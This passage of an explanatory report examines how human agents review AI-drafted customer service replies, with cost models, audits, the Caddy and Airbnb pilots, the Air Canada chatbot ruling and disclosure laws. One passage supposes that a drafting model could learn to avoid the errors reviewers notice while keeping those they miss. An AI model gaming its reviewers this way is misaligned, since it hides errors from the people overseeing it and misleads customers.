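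The skills of diagnosing a problem and judging what a customer needs are harder to give up. When the software fails, many agents can lose their drafts at once, and customers may have to wait if the agents can't manage alone. A short outage might be tolerable, but a company that had to withdraw a faulty model for a week would need people who could answer without it.

Unusual cases also need people who can work out an answer, because the model has seen few examples of them. Even without drafts, agents get little practice at these cases. Suppose an agent answers 50 messages a day, and one in 200 is about the account of a customer who has died. The agent sees such a message every four working days. If they use drafts for 40 percent of each kind of message, they write their own reply to such a message about once every seven working days. If they use drafts for 95 percent, they do so once every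 80 working days, or about four months.

Policy changes create a different problem, because a draft based on last month's rules reads just as well as a correct one. At the financial company that Fouarge and colleagues studied, product rules changed continually, and agents had to keep updating their knowledge. Someone has to notice that a draft is out of date, work out what the new rule means for the customer and correct the source the software uses.

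A company could keep a smaller group of experts for failures and difficult cases and let everyone else rely more on drafts, since not every agent needs all of these skills. But experts usually begin as ordinary agents, and people leave this work quickly. If newcomers only approve drafts, the company will eventually have to train its experts separately or hire them from companies where beginners still write their own replies.

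## Which ways of organising review make it work better?

Careful review takes time, so a company first has to decide which messages need it. It can then try to help agents catch a larger share of errors by changing what they see, how many chats they handle or what it pays them for. Most of these ideas come from other kinds of work, and few researchers have tested them on people who check written replies. Citizens Advice in Britain and Airbnb have each tried a whole system of review, with encouraging results, but neither has published the share of errors its reviewers catch.

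### Which messages are worth reviewing

Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one draft, *p* the share of drafts that contain an error, *d* the catch rate and *L* the average loss when an error reaches a customer. Review pays when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review takes 90 seconds of an agent's time at $20 an hour, so *c* is $0.50. If 5 percent of drafts contain an error and agents catch a third of those, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did, the company has to review 60 drafts to stop one error. That costs $30, so review saves money only if the average error costs more than that. If agents caught 60 percent of errors, the threshold would fall to about $17. If only 0.5 percent of drafts contained an error and agents still caught a third, it would rise to $300.

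*L* should include harm to the customer as well as refunds and extra calls. A company that counts only its own costs will review too little, because many customers who get a wrong answer never complain. The rule also leaves out what agents add to drafts that are already correct, such as noticing that someone needs a parcel by Saturday.

It is best to apply the rule to each kind of message separately. Suppose a shop sends 1,000 messages and its agents catch a third of errors:

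| | Delivery updates | Refund messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 900 | 100 |
| Drafts with an error | 2% | 10% |
| Loss per error | $5 | $60 |
| Loss prevented by review | $30 | $200 |
| Cost of review | $450 | $50 |

Reviewing only the refund messages would leave the shop $150 better off. The delivery updates could go out at once, with someone ready to take over early if a customer objects. Reviewing everything would cost $500 and save $230, so a manager who looked only at those totals might drop review altogether.

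### Estimating how often drafts are wrong

Some software gives each draft a confidence score, and a company could review only the drafts with low scores. The scores are a good guide if they match actual error rates, so that 5 percent of drafts scoring 0.95 are wrong, but nothing guarantees this. If the software retrieves last year's returns policy, for example, the draft may score high because it matches that policy perfectly. T-Tech sets its threshold according to what staff would have accepted, so drafts with errors that staff tend to miss could also score above it.

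Even an accurate score doesn't measure *L*, the loss if a wrong message is sent. If a draft promises a $2,000 refund and has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a reviewer who catches a third of errors prevents an average loss of about $13, which easily justifies a 50-cent check.

An audit gives a better estimate of *p*. The company picks drafts at random and has an expert check each one against the order, the policy and the customer's message. If the expert finds errors in 20 of 400 drafts, the best estimate is 5 percent, and the true share is probably between 3 and 8 percent. Auditing drafts with high and low scores separately would show how far the company can trust the scores. Complaints can't replace a random sample, because they include only errors customers noticed.

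Two organisations have published audits of autonomous systems, and the same method would work for drafts. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes how subject experts and automated tools assess answers about British public services. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest test to 90 percent across all topics. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared equal samples of live conversations from an old and a new version of a customer service bot in China. Reviewers using the same criteria judged 79.0 percent of conversations accurate for the old version and 89.5 percent for the new one, so the share with errors halved.

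### Changing what the agent sees

**Marking changes** could help agents check rewrites. In Maya's case, the agent would see "may" crossed out and replaced by "will", and a missing six-month limit would show up as a deletion. This takes little work, but a friendlier rewrite may change almost every word, which could hide the important change. To avoid this, the software could mark only changes to amounts, dates, conditions and words such as "may" or "unless". No experiment seems to have tested whether marking changes helps agents catch more errors, and it can't help with a new draft because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

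**Linking statements to their sources** saves the agent from searching for the right policy. But it may not help the agent catch more errors, since the clearer display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did not make people meaningfully more accurate. Links also can't show what a draft leaves out, and they may make the draft look as if someone has already checked it.

The links may also lead to the wrong documents. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues compared the sources the model cited with those people cited, scoring the overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical lists). The model scored 0.097, and only 0.134 after further training. The scale is strict, since a model that cites eight documents, including the only one a person chose, scores 0.125. Even so, an agent may have to open several links to find the relevant one.

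**Asking for the agent's answer first** is meant to stop the draft from shaping the agent's view of the problem. If the agent has already typed "no refund, limit is 30 days", a draft that offers a refund should stand out. The agent also gets some practice working out answers.

The Boston cancer doctors had in effect answered first and then edited GPT-4's drafts, yet their edited replies still resembled the drafts more than their own answers. The study didn't test this method, and nobody asked the doctors to compare the two texts, so the result doesn't show that answering first fails. But it suggests that the software should keep the agent's answer on the screen and point out any disagreement with the draft.

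Writing a full reply first would cancel most of the time a draft saves. Writing only a few words might take five seconds, and the company could ask for them only on expensive or unusual messages.

### Planting errors

A company can measure its catch rate by mixing drafts containing known errors with real ones and counting how many its agents stop. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. Biro's simulation shows that planted errors can measure how well people review text. Planted errors might also make people check more carefully, because errors become less rare, but the simulation doesn't show this.

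The planted errors should resemble real ones, for example by copying mistakes found in audits. The software must also stop planted drafts from reaching customers. If an agent presses "send" on one, the software can show the error and offer a correct draft, which slightly delays the reply.

Managers should be careful about judging individual agents on a few planted errors. An agent who catches half of all errors will, by chance, catch three or fewer out of ten about one time in six. A hundred planted errors spread across a team give a more useful figure. If the team catches 33 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 25 and 43 percent. The company also needs to count how many correct drafts agents reject or make worse.

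### Fewer chats and different pay

Handling fewer chats at once should leave agents more time to check each draft. The evidence comes mainly from studies of people monitoring machines, who became more complacent when they had other tasks to do at the same time. Nobody seems to have randomly limited the number of chats and measured how many wrong drafts agents caught. Limits also reduce the number of chats agents can finish. If Taobao's agents had kept 2 chats open instead of an average of 2.68, they might have finished up to a quarter fewer. The loss would probably be smaller than that, because customers would spend less time waiting for replies.

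Paying agents for quality as well as volume would also give them a reason to check drafts, but the measure of quality has to include accuracy, which customer ratings often don't reflect.

A company could also pay agents for checking by planting errors in some drafts and giving a bonus for each one found. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds, and an agent could earn 11 cents in that time by answering more customers. If one draft in 50 contains a planted error and a check always finds it, each bonus would have to be about $5.60 to make up for the lost earnings. The company would also need to deduct something for refusing correct drafts. No experiment on reviewing messages has tested such a bonus, so it would be sensible to try it first with a random group of agents.

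### Approval by a supervisor at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, gives free advice on problems such as debt, benefits and housing. Its group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built a tool called Caddy and developed it further with i.AI, a British government team. According to More Radio, advisers used to put callers on hold while they asked colleagues or searched documents.

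An adviser types a question for Caddy into the office's usual chat program. Caddy searches Citizens Advice's guidance and the government's website, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor can edit the draft before approving or rejecting it, according to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. *Introducing Caddy* adds that advisers see only approved answers, or the supervisor's comments if an answer is rejected. The adviser then explains the answer to the client. In early 2025, Caddy's language model was Anthropic's Claude, according to the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations' *Building Caddy* (2025).

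The supervisor knows the rules better but sees only the question as the adviser typed it, while the adviser has heard the client. The adviser might therefore notice that a correct answer doesn't fit this client, unless they stop checking because the supervisor has approved it.

The official summary, *Caddy*, reports these results from a randomised trial:

- Of Caddy's answers, 80 percent were good enough to pass to advisers without revision.
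- Drafting, checking and returning an answer took about four minutes.
- Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in giving advice.
- They were also 1.5 times as likely to resolve clients' problems.

UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* describes the last result more cautiously, as the advisers' own view of whether they could resolve the problem. The results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. Stanford Justice Innovation reports that the pilot ran for four to six weeks in six local offices and that response times fell from ten minutes to four.

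The official summary doesn't give the number of advisers or any margins of error. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) also reports that people in some of the team's control groups borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test. It doesn't say which trials this affected, but if it happened with Caddy, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect. One solution i.AI suggests is randomly assigning whole teams instead of individuals.

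The 80 percent figure is also an approval rate, although Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as the share of correct answers. Suppose 30 out of 100 answers are wrong and supervisors reject only 20 of those. They would approve the other 80, including ten wrong answers. Someone would have to audit a sample of approved answers to estimate how many are wrong.

The extra check can still be worthwhile. Suppose it costs $1 per answer, a fifth of the answers are wrong, and supervisors catch two thirds of the wrong ones. The check then saves money if the average error costs more than $7.50. Bad advice about a benefit claim can easily cost a client more than that.

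But supervisors can become a bottleneck, and some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. Citizens Advice has considered allowing this for experienced advisers. It also wants to build a bank of vetted answers that staff could use without another check. If an expert spends $10 worth of time on an answer that advisers use 200 times, the check costs 5 cents per use. Someone still has to confirm that the answer fits the client's question, and the expert has to check it again when the rules change.

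According to i.AI's page *Building better frontline services*, more than 40 offices now use Caddy and over 70 are on the waiting list. Supervisors in the pilot reviewed every answer, but according to the page, the tool sends answers for human checks "when needed". If some answers now skip that check, the pilot's results may no longer apply. The page also gives a 90 percent approval rating from advisers, but this measures how much they like the tool and isn't comparable with the supervisors' 80 percent.

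Longer texts seem to need more correction. Money Advice Trust (2026), a British debt charity, tested machine-written letters that confirm the advice a client received. Across two pilots, each with 20 advisers, the software wrote 561 letters. The charity judged that just over 45 percent could go out unchanged and another 47 percent needed no more than two or three minutes of editing. An adviser still has to read every letter to find out how much editing it needs.

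### Learning from agents' choices at Airbnb

When an agent edits a draft, the company gets two versions of the reply, the one the agent rejected and the one they sent. The company can train the model to make the sent version more likely and the rejected one less likely. An agent's choice between two drafts gives the same kind of pair.

Airbnb tested this in a pilot published in October 2025, called Agent-in-the-Loop. Forty agents, serving customers in the United States, compared two drafts in each of more than 5,000 cases and labelled their reasons, the sources and any missing information. The company had previously trained its models on labels that staff produced separately from their customer work. Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on later cases:

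| Measure | Original models | Separate labels | Agents' live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top eight | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness, from 0 to 1 | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies, from 0 to 1 | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

If the last row shows the share of correct replies, live labels cut errors from about 15 to 12 percent. The older method also achieved more than half of that improvement. The main advantage of live labels may be speed, because Airbnb could update its models in weeks instead of three months. Agents' use of drafts also rose by 4.5 percent.

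Most of these results are for a model that others have since surpassed. Repeating the training with other models raised helpfulness from 0.37 to 0.64 for a Llama model with three billion parameters, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for one with 70 billion. A company with a strong model may therefore gain much less from this training.

Labelling also took a lot of time. The median times for the four steps add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day at the agents' rate of 11 cases. The averages add up to almost 16 minutes, perhaps partly because agents left some cases open while doing something else. Zhao and colleagues report that these agents were about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling, which is surprising unless the agents had time to spare.

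A second experiment with about 2,000 cases suggests a way to interrupt agents less. For three of the steps, agents' labels were about as reliable when added after the conversation as during it. Only the reports of missing information were better when agents made them immediately, matching reviewers' judgements 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 percent when they made them later. An agent in a busy chat could note what was missing and leave the other questions until later.

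#### How careless approval spoils the training data

If agents send a poor draft unchanged, the company may record it as a good example for training the model. Suppose 50 drafts contain an error and agents catch a third of them. They correct about 17, and the other 33 go into the training data as successful replies. The model then gets about twice as many examples that reward errors as examples that correct them.

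The model that writes the drafts may learn to avoid the mistakes agents notice but keep making the ones they miss. Agents would then edit less and use more drafts, which would look like progress even if the remaining errors were harder to catch.

Airbnb filters its data, partly by looking for contradictions between what agents reported and what they did. For example, an agent might say they preferred one draft but send the other, or mark a policy as irrelevant and then follow it. The filter removed 14.3 percent of the examples for the models that find documents and 34.5 percent of those for the model that writes replies. It improved document search and citations, but correctness was 0.880 with or without it.

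Searching for contradictions also misses consistent carelessness. An agent who prefers a draft with a false promise, reports using it and sends it has not contradicted themselves. To catch this, a company would need experts to audit a random sample of the drafts that agents sent unchanged. It could also plant errors in drafts to identify teams that approve almost anything, and leave those teams' approvals out of the training data.

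Agents can also prefer drafts that they are not willing to send. When Airbnb trained a model on drafts that agents had clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citations got worse. When Airbnb trained only on the preferred drafts that agents had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but citations improved.

An edit doesn't always show what was wrong with the draft. If an agent adds "I'll make sure it arrives before the wedding", the model should not learn to mention weddings. Even when the draft contains a real error, the cause may lie outside the model that writes the text. In one test of the Chinese bot, Wu and colleagues found that the right help article was among the top 50 search results for 97 percent of questions but came first for only 56 percent. Replacing the language model with GPT-4o changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage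 point, so the company worked on the search ranking instead. In a later test on 200 conversations, the improved ranking raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.5 percent. The gain is uncertain because it amounts to only four more correct conversations. Agents' reasons for their edits could help a company decide which part of the system to check.

### Should the strongest agents get fewer drafts?

The evidence that drafts harm the strongest agents is too weak to justify taking the drafts away. A milder precaution is to show these agents a draft only when they ask for one. They could then answer familiar questions in their own words and still get help with unusual ones. A company could test this by randomly assigning half of its experienced agents to receive drafts on request and the other half to receive a draft for every message.

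Experienced agents may also be best suited to review messages where errors are expensive. Suppose newcomers catch 20 percent of errors and experienced agents 45 percent, roughly the rates in the mammogram experiment. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong and a review by either group costs $0.50, a newcomer's review pays for itself only when an error costs more than $50, while an experienced agent's does so from about $22. Experienced agents' time costs more, but it would have to cost more than twice as much to cancel this advantage.

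Newcomers could therefore keep using machine-written drafts, since they seem to benefit most from them, but need a second person's approval for large refunds and other costly promises. The company should relax this rule when audits, rather than customer ratings, show that people with similar experience catch enough errors.

### Measuring whether review works

To see what reviewers contribute, a company can audit both the draft and the message that the agent sent. Suppose it does this for 1,000 random cases and finds:

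| | Correct when sent | Wrong when sent |
|---|---|---|
| Draft was correct | 940 | 10 |
| Draft was wrong | 20 | 30 |

The agents fixed 20 of the 50 faulty drafts, a catch rate of 40 percent, but also spoiled ten correct ones. Customers therefore received 40 wrong messages instead of 50. If each review cost $0.50, the company spent $500 to prevent ten errors, or $50 for each. Counting only the errors that agents caught would understate the cost at $25 each.

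Usage rates and edit counts would not reveal any of this. Response times, customer ratings and repeat contact can still help spot other problems, such as long waits. It also helps to look at the individual errors in the audit. If the ten spoiled messages all give last year's returns period, telling agents about the new rule would prevent as many wrong messages as raising the catch rate from 40 to 60 percent.

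## What must customers be told, and who answers for an approved message?

California and the European Union both require a notice on some machine-written messages, but they make exceptions for text that a person has reviewed. So in most cases a company doesn't have to tell customers that software drafted a reply if an agent approved it, though the company is probably still responsible for what the reply says. Lawmakers made these exceptions on the assumption that review protects customers, but it often protects them less than lawmakers expected.

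### How people react to a label

In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) separated people's reactions to a text from their reactions to the label saying who wrote it. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient committee at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina rated replies to imaginary patients. One patient wanted a repeat prescription, another asked about a side effect, and a third had a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote half of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half, which doctors edited minimally. The label named a human author or an AI author, or was missing. The researchers combined texts and labels at random, so some labels were false.

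People rated GPT-3.5's replies 0.30 points higher than doctors' replies for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 compared with a human label. The AI label's effect didn't clearly differ between the two kinds of reply, so a GPT-3.5 reply labeled as AI would still score about 0.2 points higher for satisfaction than an unlabeled doctor's reply.

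GPT-3.5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which may be why people liked them. The respondents were volunteers, most had a degree, and none was waiting for a real answer. Their reactions to the label may also be out of date, since people now have much more experience with AI.

Replies with a human label and replies with no label got similar ratings. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a person wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, when a company doesn't say who wrote a reply, most customers will think the agent did.

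Other experiments, including the German ones with false labels described earlier, suggest that people favour text they believe a person wrote. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Robinson and others that had only five volunteers, too few to show much. The volunteers read answers to questions about enlarged prostates and preferred the chatbots' answers, but answers labelled as human scored higher for empathy than those labelled as a chatbot's.

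Readers are also poor at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a message. In a study by Nov and others in the same review, 392 Americans identified the author correctly about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Their trust in chatbots fell as the questions became more complex. At Duke, however, the label mattered about as much for a repeat prescription as for a possible cancer.

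All of these results except the German ones come from medical messages. Customers may care less about who wrote a delivery update, but we found no similar experiment with customer service messages.

Customers care about being able to reach a person. Davison (2026), in *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*, reports that the research company Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made customer service easier, but 87 percent said companies that use it must offer a way to reach a human agent. Customers unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

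Gartner did not ask whether a person should read every message. A system whose replies nobody reviews would still give customers what they asked for if it had a button that connected them to an agent. A company whose agents approve every email might not meet that request if customers have no way to ask for help with an unusual problem.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on who is responsible when a company's software misinforms a customer. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

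Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction within a week and was refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still wouldn't pay.

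Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

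The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so two mistakes in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

Nobody at the airline had reviewed the chatbot's answer, so the ruling doesn't directly cover a message that an employee approved. But its reasoning suggests that approval would make it even harder for a company to deny responsibility. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its human representatives or its chatbot told customers, and the tribunal noted that it never explained why.

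It is less clear whether review could help a company defend itself. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. If a shop trains its agents, gives them time to check each draft against the policy and audits their work, it could argue that it took reasonable care even if one agent misses a wrong date. Its argument would be weaker if agents had ten seconds per draft and couldn't open the policy. The ruling doesn't settle how much checking is enough. A customer might also have a contract claim, where the company's care may not matter.

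The ruling also has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Air Canada's defence was also thin: it relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, and it provided no information about how the chatbot worked.

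### Blaming the agent who pressed "send"

A company may compensate the customer and then blame the agent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the agent's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest the controls of an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little power to prevent it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The captain whom the Navy charged after the USS John McCain's collision was in a similar position.

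Suppose a draft gives a customer 60 days to return a lamp when the limit is 30. The agent has no permission to open the article containing the rule, and two other customers are waiting. The agent approves the draft, the customer returns the lamp after 50 days, and the shop has to honour the promise. The agent's name is beside the message in the log, so a supervisor marks the agent down for carelessness. The agent could have refused the draft but had no particular reason to suspect it. The company had chosen the software, restricted the article and set the workload.

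It would be fairer to blame an agent who had the policy on the screen and plenty of time. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, described earlier, are also a reasonable test of whether an agent deserves blame. An approval in a log proves only that the agent clicked. To judge whether the agent could have caught the error, a company would also have to record which sources the agent could open and how many chats they were handling.

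There seem to be no published figures on how often companies discipline agents for drafts they approved. Blaming agents can also make review worse, because agents who expect a penalty for every mistake that gets through have a reason to hide errors they notice after sending, when the company could still correct them.

### Notices on medical messages in California

California's AB 3030 requires a machine-written message about a patient's clinical information to state that generative AI produced it and to explain how to contact a person (California Legislature, 2024). Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

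The law took effect in January 2025. According to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*, it does not cover administrative matters such as appointments and bills. So a hospital's billing team can send machine-written messages without this notice, whether or not anyone on staff reads them first. For a clinical message, approval by an unlicensed receptionist would not remove the duty to include the notice. Clinics that break the law risk fines and action against their licences, and doctors can face disciplinary action.

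Legislators added the exception after the bill was introduced, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that required a notice on reviewed messages too, but let the notice mention the review.

The words "read and reviewed" set no minimum time and don't require the provider to check any particular fact. In Biro's simulation, doctors missed about two thirds of the errors in drafts they were asked to review. If a doctor reads a draft and sends it without catching an error, the message is still exempt from the notice requirement, just as it would be if the doctor had checked every line.

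### Where an approved reply falls under the EU's AI Act

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as customer service chatbots, must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must carry a notice unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

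An agent-approved reply to one customer fits neither rule well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat private professional correspondence as unpublished, so the second rule does not apply. They also say that a customer service representative's use of AI to help write to people is not an example of direct interaction. Where a service mixes machine-written and human replies, the machine-written ones need a notice unless people have "properly reviewed and sent" them and are the customer's main contacts.

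An approved reply can therefore usually go out without a notice, but a company can't avoid the rule just by making it possible for someone to step in. If Taobao's service operated in the EU, the autonomous system's own messages would need a notice, even with an agent watching. An email like the one from Cursor's "Sam" would need one too. The Commission expects reminders during the conversation in riskier settings, including complaints handling.

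| How the message goes out | Clinical message in California | Private customer message in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks the draft and sends it | No notice, if the person is a licensed provider | No notice |
| A person sends the draft without reading it | Notice | Unclear, but probably a notice |
| The machine replies and a person can step in | Notice | Notice on the machine's replies |

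The middle row is unclear in the EU because the guidelines don't define "properly reviewed" for private replies. For published text, however, they require the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or quickly approving the text is not enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI substantially changes the text after the review.

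That would be a sensible standard for customer messages too. An agent would fail it by improving the greeting without opening the order, or by checking a reply and then pressing a "friendlier" button that changes "may" to "will". But the guidelines do not apply this standard to private replies, and they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark machine-generated text so that other software can detect it. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment of the Act, providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Customers can't see the mark, so it does not replace a notice. The main exceptions, such as those for standard editing or for changes that leave the meaning largely intact, depend on what the software does, not on whether an agent reviews the result.

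#### Automation bias in the Act

The Act addresses careless approval, but in rules that don't cover most customer service. Article 14 requires that high-risk systems have human oversight and that the people overseeing them be able to stay aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include judging whether someone can have a loan, a job or certain public benefits, but not drafting replies about late parcels or broken kettles.

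Even for high-risk systems, these rules are not yet in force. The 2026 amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as lending and recruitment. For AI in certain regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

### A right to reach a person

Spain has gone further on customers' access to human staff with Law 10/2025, a customer service law published in its official gazette in December 2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). The law covers companies of any size that provide basic services such as water, energy, transport and post. It also covers other consumer businesses with at least 250 employees, a yearly turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow the rules for their own industries first.

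Customers of these companies can ask to be served by a human, and the company has to prove that it complies. According to CAEB, a business association in the Balearic Islands, the law took effect on 28 December 2025 and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt. CAEB advises companies to let customers switch from a bot to a person at any point in a conversation, including the start.

The Spanish law does not require anyone to review a bot's messages before customers see them. But it lets customers demand service that comes from a person and is not automatic or mechanical. If an agent keeps sending the bot's drafts without reading them, a customer could argue that the service is still automatic. It is too early to know whether that argument would succeed, because the gazette's text does not mention drafts and companies are still adapting to the law.

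### Should reviewed messages be exempt?

There are good reasons to exempt reviewed messages from labelling. If an agent has checked a reply and taken responsibility for it, the customer learns little from a notice about who wrote the first draft. People also stop noticing labels they see everywhere, a problem the Commission calls "banner blindness". An exemption also gives companies a reason to have a person check their messages.

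But it rewards quick approval as much as careful checking, and quick approval takes less time. According to the Commission, notices about direct interaction should help people decide how far to trust a system. By that reasoning, an exemption should depend on whether review makes messages more reliable. If agents catch only a third of the errors, most still reach customers, and there is little reason to require a notice on unreviewed messages but not on reviewed ones. The exemption is much easier to defend if agents catch 80 percent.

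The Duke results suggest that a notice would do companies little harm, since more than three quarters of the ratings were positive whatever the label said and when there was none. Cavalier and colleagues did not test whether people who saw an AI label were better at spotting mistakes, so the results don't show that a notice would help customers. The researchers argue that patients have a right to know where their information comes from, regardless of how it affects satisfaction. They also cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who doubts that a bare notice means much to patients and thinks that a full technical explanation might overwhelm them.

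The wording of a notice can also mislead. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of the respondents to rank five notices. The most popular, which a third ranked first, was "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That is accurate if the doctor rewrote most of the draft, but misleading if the doctor only clicked to approve it. California's earlier idea of mentioning the review has a similar weakness, because "Our staff have checked this message" could make customers trust a reply too much if the check took two seconds.

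A better rule would make the exemption depend on evidence. A regulator could ask a company to show, from audits of drafts and sent messages, that its reviewers catch most serious errors, just as Spain makes companies prove that they comply with its law. A company without such evidence would have to tell the customer that software drafted the reply and how to reach someone who can correct it. Small companies might find the audits too expensive, but they could use the notice instead.
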